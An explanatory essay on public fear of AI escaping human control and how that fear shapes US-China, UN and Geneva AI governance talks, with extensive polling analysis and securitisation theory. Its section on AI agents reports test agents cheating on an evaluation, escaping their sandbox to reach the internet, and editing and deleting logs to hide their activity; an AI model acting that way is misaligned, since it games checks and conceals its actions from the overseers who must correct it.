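# Public fear of losing sovereignty to machines and its effect on AI governance negotiations

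## What it means to lose sovereignty to machines, and where states negotiate about it

Loss of sovereignty to machines is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will make decisions of public importance that people can no longer correct or reverse. Novelists and engineers have written about it for more than 150 years. Diplomats took it up much later, but by the end of 2026 they were including it in declarations. On 21 September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should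 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Surveys find a good deal of public worry about AI, but that worry covers several different things, and governments have their own reasons for wanting humans in command. Statements calling for human command are therefore not necessarily a result of public worry.

### Sovereignty, and who might take it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry gives the word's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, not just the power to do so, and it rests on a source that people acknowledge, nowadays usually a body of law. Supreme means that nobody inside the territory ranks above the holder, which is how a sovereign differs from a police chief or a corporate executive. The holder can be a king, a people acting through a constitution, or a communist party. Sovereignty also means that other states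 may not interfere. It need not cover every matter, and many members of the European Union govern their own defence but not their own currency.

A machine could hardly take sovereignty from anyone under this definition, because nobody recognises its right to command. A government that could not stop an AI system would keep its legal sovereignty but lose the means to exercise it. This is roughly what people mean by losing sovereignty to machines. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* suggests that for both the United States and China, building superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) "could mean ceding sovereignty, rather than entrenching it". The loss might also happen gradually, with no change in law, if officials kept signing what a system recommended until nobody was left who could check it.

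Sovereignty here means final authority over a territory and its people, and the fear is that humans will stop exercising it. Public debate conflates this fear with two others.

One fear is of the machine's owner, which may be a company or a rival state. In summer 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a UN scientific panel treated the breach as evidence about losing control of AI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary liability. Concern about rival states appeared in September 2026, when Sarah Heck, head of public policy at the AI company Anthropic, told a forum that the United States had to keep its lead because "you cannot do safety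 from second place", the Los Angeles Times reported.

The other is the fear of an international regulator. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported after the November summit. Of all these losses, this one fits the textbook definition best, because states that set up a body with power to inspect laboratories or forbid a training run would hand over a recognised right to decide, much as EU members did with trade. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has drawn attention to a call for a step in this direction, an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

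The subject here is the loss of sovereignty to machines themselves. Fears of losing it to their owners or to regulators matter because they explain much of how states respond to that possibility. A government that slows its own laboratories may fall behind a rival. If it seeks a treaty to slow the rival too, the treaty will need inspectors, who limit the freedom of both states. Someone who sincerely fears losing sovereignty to machines can therefore still oppose every available remedy.

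### Early statements of the fear

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler argued that machines improve far faster than plants or animals, and that humans do the work of natural selection on them by building whichever ones serve best. He also argued that more and more people spend their lives tending machines, and that humans will come to be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, kept and mostly treated kindly. Eventually, he wrote, machines "will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

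Butler's letter is at least half a joke (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but the ending is serious enough. He recommends destroying every machine at once, and adds that if readers think this is impossible, their servitude has already begun.

Nearly a century later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, cited Butler but gave a different reason for concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science on 6 May 1960, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He offered modest evidence, which was that programs that learned checkers could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that even if humans can understand anything a machine does,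 they may understand it too late to correct it, just as a driver with working brakes hits a wall if he reacts too slowly. When people can't intervene while a machine is acting, they have to rely on the instructions they gave it beforehand, so Wiener warned that the purpose put into the machine had better be the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a nuclear war, for example, a machine that had learned from war games could sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules of the games had left survival out.

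Butler thought people would become too dependent on machines to want to stop them, and Wiener thought people would be too slow to stop them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was closer to Butler when he argued against a "handover" of society to AI in a November 2026 essay that VOA summarised. Military worries about the pace of automated decisions still draw on Wiener's idea.

At this stage only a few writers and scientists were alarmed, and neither text is evidence that the public was afraid. Wiener complained that "the man in the street" was too sure that machines could do only what people had put into them, and that many had "pooh-poohed" the danger for that reason.

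### AI agents and loss of control

The machines that alarm people in 2026 are mostly AI agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes them as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot responds to questions or instructions. An agent might book a trip, negotiate with a supplier or write and run computer code. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may mistakenly make a payment or delete a file.

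The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts on its own and people cannot reliably steer it, keep it within limits or shut it down. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

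The panel found all of them in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. According to the panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents set out to cheat on the evaluation, a goal no developer had assigned, and in doing so escaped their restricted test environment and reached the internet. dpa-AFX reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped until the victim raised the alarm, and the agents had edited and deleted activity logs. Tampering with the logs goes beyond both of the early warnings, since Butler imagined machines without evil passions and Wiener imagined literal-minded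 machines that did not hide what they had done.

The brief distinguishes this from ordinary malfunction. Greater competence helps a system that errs because it lacks knowledge, but it can make matters worse when a system is working steadily towards the wrong goal, because the system gets better at reaching that goal.

Researchers disagree about how much the episode proves. Tucker and colleagues see a company that failed to supervise its own experiment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly concedes this, since its own "immediate lesson" is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But the panel also thinks that current training methods can themselves lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If negligence was the whole problem, one country's courts and regulators can deal with it, and states have little to negotiate. If the panel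 is right, states have much to negotiate, because the problem exists wherever anyone trains such agents and one country's law will not contain it.

This loss of control was small compared with the one people fear. Humans failed to direct and constrain the agents for a time, then stopped them, and no state lost authority over anything. A loss of control would become a loss of sovereignty only if it lasted and reached things that states govern with, such as armed forces, payment systems or power grids. The panel does not predict this, but it also does not accept uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

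Governments most often name human control as the remedy, meaning that a person must make high-stakes decisions or be able to overrule the machine. The official wording is often looser. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Trump-Xi understanding is that humans should "always be involved" and that "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Trump administration uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general, so the statement also covers systems far short of superintelligence. A person can be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Wiener would have asked whether the person has enough time and information to refuse.

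### Where states negotiate

The United States and China talk directly, and their presidents met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists an agreement to improve communication on AI risks among the results. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Any decision there needs the consent of all 128 parties, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The largest groups of states meet at the AI summits that governments have hosted since 2023 and in UN bodies such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on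 AI governance* (2026) announced the Dialogue's first session for July 2026.

The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes a runaway weapon. The Geneva talks cover only weapons, so an accident like the Hugging Face breach is outside their scope, however much it frightens people. The United States and China can discuss both, but only on their own behalf.

### From fear to agreed text

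Public fear can change an international agreement only through a series of steps. First, people become afraid. Someone with standing then presents the danger as a threat to survival, which scholars call securitisation. Legislators, voters, firms or party colleagues press the government to act, and the government changes what it demands or what it will accept. Finally, the other side agrees to a text. The process can stop at any step, and at each step something other than public fear can produce the same result.

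| Link | What would count as evidence | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fear to security claim | Officials take up the danger after public worry rises, and refer to that worry | Officials learn of the danger from intelligence or laboratories, and the public follows them |
| Security claim to domestic pressure | Legislators or campaigners cite the threat when they make new demands | Groups that already wanted to restrain AI companies adopt the language |
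| Domestic pressure to negotiating position | Instructions, drafts or memoirs show a government giving way to people who could block a deal | A government cites opinion at home to defend a position it already held |
| Negotiating position to agreed text | A state accepts a commitment that it had resisted | Both sides sign words that cost them nothing |

The hardest problem is that one event can influence the public and the government separately. The Los Angeles Times reported that new AI models had "spooked" parts of the Trump administration, which over the summer of 2026 came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. The Hugging Face breach was in the news that same summer. If polls showed worry rising in August and policy then shifted in September, the sequence would fit equally well whether the government had listened to voters or had read the incident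 reports and would have acted even if no voter had heard of them.

China's example suggests that officials can become worried about AI without pressure from voters, since Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told the newspaper that Beijing was growing more concerned about loss of control and was watching the American incidents "very closely". China's spy chief had just published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. This does not show that American officials became worried without public pressure. In the week before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump called the growing concern over AI dangers a "hoax". If public fear pushed his government towards talks, it probably did so through people other than the president.

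Better evidence would come from cases where public alarm and government policy did not change together, such as when officials acted before the news broke, a frightened public faced a government that did nothing, or two countries received the same news with different degrees of alarm and then took different positions. Private written records of the reasons for a decision help most. Historians of the early nuclear age can often consult such papers, but the record of the 2026 AI talks is mostly communiqués, press reports and interviews. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement is even less well documented. VOA notes that it appears in no written statement released after the meeting, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

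## What the public fears, how strongly, and what moves it

In US polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities wanted humans to keep control of AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten said so, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). It is less clear how many people specifically fear losing control to machines, or how much that fear matters to them when pollsters aren't asking about it. Polls in other countries are mostly about AI in general, and there is little evidence from China.

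### Support for an off switch

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters directly about control of AI (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure action on it. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any of these statements, and Democrats and Republicans differed by at most five points.

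These figures probably overstate how settled the opinion is. The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people sign up for. It weighted the sample to match the population on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but its 4.2-point margin of error doesn't account for other differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. The statements also didn't mention any trade-offs. Hardly anyone objects to an off switch in the abstract, and respondents with no view tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The statement about Congress contains two claims, so someone who thought the risk was serious but wanted Congress to stay out of it had no good way to answer.

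Pollsters who were not campaigning on the issue found a similar demand for regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file and interviewed on 15–18 May. In that poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

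None of those questions mentions losing control, however, and people may want regulation because of deepfakes or electricity bills. An October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, came closer to the subject. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. But a person could give that answer and still expect the safeguards to be in place.

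### Fear of machines and fear of their users

In September 2026, two pollsters with no stake in regulation asked about machines acting by themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

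So more people fear the owners of AI than fear AI itself, although many evidently fear both. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, Semafor reported.

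The CBS respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most of them also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, and American voters are split on working with other countries. In a Fox News poll, 51% said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% said it should act independently, with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other.

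Everyday harms worry people at least as much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey that asked 1,320 adults how AI would affect several areas of life over the next ten years. Of those surveyed, 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, and 58% on employment, but only 39% expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative. Some people who expect AI to harm privacy must therefore think it will be tolerable on balance, perhaps because of medicine, where 57% expected a positive effect when Annenberg asked in the spring.

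Annenberg did not ask about loss of control, so its list can't show where that fear ranks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison. Its main source is a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) by the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI. In that survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also reports that concern about loss-of-control scenarios had stayed at around 60% in various polls. So when people rate dangers one at a time, fear of losing control looks about as common as fear for jobs.

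The fears also tend to occur together. CBS News reported that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects, so a poll on worry about "AI" may be measuring worry about work.

Many people also doubt that a machine could have aims of its own. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults about generative AI, which writes text and makes images, in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face breach. Of these adults, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about a third disagreed. Wiener was already complaining about this belief in 1960. The danger also seemed remote to many respondents. Almost half rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only about a quarter gave it the same rating for themselves.

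### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's own data show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When the institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the same voters had to choose between a ban and mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Both supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore accurately cite the poll in their favor.

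The institute repeated the exercise with local data centres, keeping the wording of the ban identical. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Most of these voters seem to have objected to having no rules, and chose the ban when it was the only other choice.

Results from different pollsters diverge in a similar way. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First ran on 13–15 September 2026. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) counted all three groups to get the majority in its headline. Without the moderate answers, the share would have been 37%.

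| Subject | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Danger to humanity | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 37% significant or almost certain | Blaze Media |
| Halting development | Which of four options on pace should US companies follow? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety | Quinnipiac University Poll |
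| Halting development | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% pause | Blaze Media |
| Foreign partners | Do you support coordinating with allies on standards? | 55% support, 26% oppose | AI Policy Institute |
| Foreign partners | Should the US coordinate with other countries or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently | Balara |

*The questions are in paraphrase.*

The polls also differ in sample and date, so wording does not explain every gap in the table, but it probably explains some of them. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, and 47% chose it, presumably including many who would have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been to carry on. "Allies" sounds friendlier than "other countries" and excludes China, the country with which an agreement would matter most.

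Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of 1,785 survey questions, has the same pattern on a larger scale. Agreement averages 61.6% on questions about concern over superintelligence and loss of control, and 28.2% on questions about the perceived risk of extinction.

The age pattern reverses from one poll to another. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the difference may be because the institute sampled likely voters and Annenberg sampled all adult citizens. Another possible reason is that older people are uneasy about AI without expecting it to do much damage.

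### Agreement and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. Politicians have reason to care more about salience than about agreement, because a voter who agrees that AI needs an off switch may never think about it again. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, people ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues add that public searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a much-publicised statement on the risk in 2023.

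A year later, AI seemed to have risen among the public's concerns. GZERO Media (2026) reported on 22 June that Public First had surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, although they also named job losses and misuse.

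The two surveys asked different questions, so they should not be read as a trend. Seismic asked how important problems are now, while Public First asked about the next five years, which makes people more likely to name a technology whose worst effects are still to come. Also, a third of respondents named AI among their top concerns, which is a lower bar than naming it as their main one. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In discussing the results, the magazine Social Europe called AI "a low-salience but high-intensity issue" and warned that politicians cannot build a coalition on AI but can easily lose one over it.

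American voters do not yet see AI as an issue that separates the parties. In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any area. In AI Policy Institute polling, 74% of respondents thought AI would become a more important political issue.

### Differences between countries

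Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, even though their companies lead the industry. In the Public First survey, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Mandate found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In several continental countries, more than four in ten people were neutral or undecided.

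An article in Social Europe suggests that AI's drawbacks are more visible in the United States. Some 63% of Americans told Mandate that a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries was a third to a half as large. GZERO Media reports that people in poorer countries often link AI with economic growth and wider opportunity. If these explanations are right, the gap between countries has more to do with money and local disruption than with different beliefs about runaway machines.

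Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, in which more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. Across countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Foreigners therefore have less trust in the two governments best placed to restrain advanced AI than in the EU. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries the AI Index compares, which averaged 54%.

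Neither Public First nor Pew surveyed people in China, but the AI Index includes Chinese data from Ipsos, a polling company that questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Chinese respondents were among the most excited in the world about products and services that use AI, and fewer than half said these made them nervous. More than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% thought it would save them time, compared with 56% across all countries. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks had grown by nine points since 2022.

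These numbers should be treated cautiously. The AI Index notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data separately and that they may not appear in Ipsos's published reports. Discussing a different international survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, it also warns that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. Differences between countries in that survey persisted after controlling for age and education, so Chinese optimism is probably not just an effect of sampling. But such controls don't help if people hesitate to tell a stranger their criticisms of a technology that their government promotes.

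The larger problem is that the Ipsos questions are about products, jobs and daily life, so they don't measure how many Chinese people fear a loss of control. A person can like a translation app and still be afraid of an AI system that nobody can stop. The Chinese public appears less worried about AI than the American public, but it is unknown whether it is also less worried about losing sovereignty to machines.

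### What moves opinion

ChatGPT's release changed public fear of AI more than anything since. In its 32-country survey of June 2026, Ipsos (2026) reports that attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have not shifted much since.

Americans have slowly become more negative about AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 73% worried about its increased use, up from 68% in 2023, according to *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (The Star, 2026). Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In that survey, conducted with Bentley University, nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) reports that the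 share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Annenberg has the best evidence on short-term change because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Between the spring and the summer, their expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, and neither did the share who thought the government had regulated AI too little. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

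#### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This technique, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important. A message scores zero if respondents pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

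Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI ends humanity), and existential risk came last of the six themes. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by calling the theme the lowest performer "across all demographics".

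The paper offers three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for any of these in the case of AI. The researchers also have an interest in the subject, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. This doesn't obviously bias the result, because people worried about catastrophic risk would presumably have preferred to find that talking about it works.

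A message that comes last in a forced ranking may still have an effect, since the ranking shows only that people found the other messages more compelling. What they find compelling in a survey may not be what gets them to write to Congress. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also had no theme for losing control without extinction, so we don't know whether a message about officials who can no longer overrule a system, or a power grid that nobody can switch off, would have done better or worse.

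#### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about that risk but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more.

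This fits the message test reasonably well. Extinction warnings can raise concern about extinction, but that concern starts low and competes with stronger worries. However, a single headline is a weak treatment, and the experiments don't show how months of such coverage would affect the way journalists and legislators use the limited time they have for AI.

#### The Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Annenberg's summer interviews ended on 19 July, so they are a baseline from before the public could know that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

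Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the breach. In its September survey, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its 30 March poll, when views on AI had already worsened. If the breach had turned many people against AI in general, the numbers should have shifted somewhat. But a question about daily life is a poor way to detect the breach's effect, because someone could find the breach alarming and still expect AI to be useful at work.

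None of these pollsters asked the same question about losing control shortly before and shortly after July. The AI Policy Institute's 84% in June and Quinnipiac's 73% in September don't show a fall, because the two polls put different questions to different populations. Politico's September poll began just as current and former Anthropic employees were warning in the news that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development. Any alarm in that poll could be due to the breach, the warnings or both.

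Campaigners thought the breach would help them. Engagious (2026), a US firm that tests political messages, studied reactions to messages about AI risk in August. It recommended a story that starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to the breach as an emerging problem, then to future catastrophes, and ends with the regulations that would prevent them. The breach connects the harms people already care about with the ones that score badly. The firm says this narrative works with men and women of both ideologies. Its study is evidence of how the story persuades people when it is told well, but is only weak evidence of how the breach affected people who merely saw it in the news.

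### The charge that campaigners manufacture the fear

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley argued in 2024 that the alarm over AI is a "technopanic", in which fear of a technology far exceeds the evidence of harm. In their account, activists and the press amplify extreme scenarios, and politicians respond with rules that hold back useful technology. Others accuse AI companies of fueling the alarm, since an executive who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) described the Politico result as Americans "buying" what AI leaders had told them.

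The charge is partly true. Organisations that want regulation paid for several of the most quoted polls on loss of control, and they chose the questions. In the Engagious work, people who want guardrails tested which order of fears persuades best. Scientists and executives who warn of catastrophe also get a great deal of coverage.

The surveys don't show that this effort created the fear. Concern about loss of control was already around 60% in 2023, and Trippenbach and colleagues found it steady two years later, after much campaigning. They found no strong evidence that concern about existential risk grew in that period, which they considered a failure of their own side's communication. Pollsters who aren't campaigning also find widespread worry when they ask about machines acting on their own. AI executives also seem unlikely to have planted the fear, since 45% of Americans say they have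 no trust in them at all and another 29% say "not so much".

That last point is weaker than it looks, because people may believe an executive they distrust when he says something that seems to be against his interest. Concern could also be both steady and exaggerated, since decades of films about murderous machines could have produced the 60% before any campaigner arrived. The surveys can't show whether the fear is excessive, because that depends on how dangerous the systems are.

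Polls suggest that the public is not panicking. The AI Index reports that when the US public and experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, the public expects slower progress 71% of the time. Four in ten Americans use AI regularly, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Very few of the people CBS News surveyed wanted to stop AI completely. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred standards to a ban by three to one, whereas people who were panicking would probably have chosen the ban.

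## How governments turn the fear into a matter of security

A government that shares the public's worry about AI, or wants to look as if it does, can regulate AI much as it regulates cars or medicines, with standards, inspections and fines. It can also declare that AI puts survival at risk. That declaration brings in defence and intelligence officials and makes secrecy and haste easier to justify. It also shapes what the government can offer other states, depending on the danger it names. A rival state is a possible partner if the danger is a machine that nobody can stop, but slowing down looks like surrender if the danger is that the rival will build the machine first.

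### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach is known as the Copenhagen School, gave the standard account of such declarations in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how people come to treat something as a security matter, rather than how dangerous it really is, and called this process securitisation. It starts when an actor declares that something valuable, the referent object, will not survive unless people act at once and put aside the usual rules. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the claim only has to persuade the audience and need not be true.

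The 2020 pandemic is a familiar example. Ministers said the virus would overwhelm hospitals and kill very large numbers of people, most citizens and legislatures agreed, and governments closed schools and ordered people to stay at home. Influenza also kills many people every winter, but no government has persuaded its public to accept a lockdown for it.

The process can fail at any step. For example, the speaker may have no authority. Samuel Butler's call to destroy every machine had all the elements of a security claim, but he was an unknown correspondent in a provincial newspaper, and no one acted on it.

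The audience may also reject the warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had more authority than Butler when he called for slower development in September 2026, since his company builds the systems he was warning about. Trump, who had the power to act, still rejected the idea, although polls that month suggested that most Americans wanted development to slow. The theory is vague about which audience counts. In a democracy it may be voters, legislators or a handful of officials, and they may disagree.

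People can also accept that the danger exists but reject the exceptional measure. For example, most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose safety standards, which belong to ordinary politics, over a ban.

Convincing everyone that AI is a matter of survival can make the danger worse, because the exceptional measure they choose may be to build it faster.

### Why warnings on behalf of humanity fail

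In a doctoral dissertation he completed shortly before his death in March 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so rarely mobilise against dangers that could destroy everyone. He started from macrosecuritisation, Buzan and Wæver's term for security claims about something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or the whole species. Sears defined macrosecuritisation as failing when someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns that humanity's survival is at risk and proposes an extraordinary solution, but states do too little to remove the danger.

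There is no world government to declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers decide whether such a warning succeeds. Sears thought that they are drawn to two competing stories. In the first, the technology is the enemy, all states are in danger together, and they should restrain themselves and each other, even if they lose some sovereignty. In the second, a foreign state is the enemy, the technology is its weapon, and the answer is to get ahead. Pausing a training run therefore protects humanity in the first story but exposes the nation in the second. Sears argued that macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the other state more than they fear the common danger.

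He named three conditions that decide which story wins. One is whether the distribution of power is stable. A state that expects its position to last can accept limits without losing much. When positions are shifting, the leader fears that a rival will use any pause to catch up, and the rival fears that limits will make its inferiority permanent. According to the Los Angeles Times, researchers and industry experts believe that the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which advanced AI models train their successors, could pull so far ahead that competitors never catch up. Anyone who believes this will see the balance of power in AI as unstable, whoever is ahead today.

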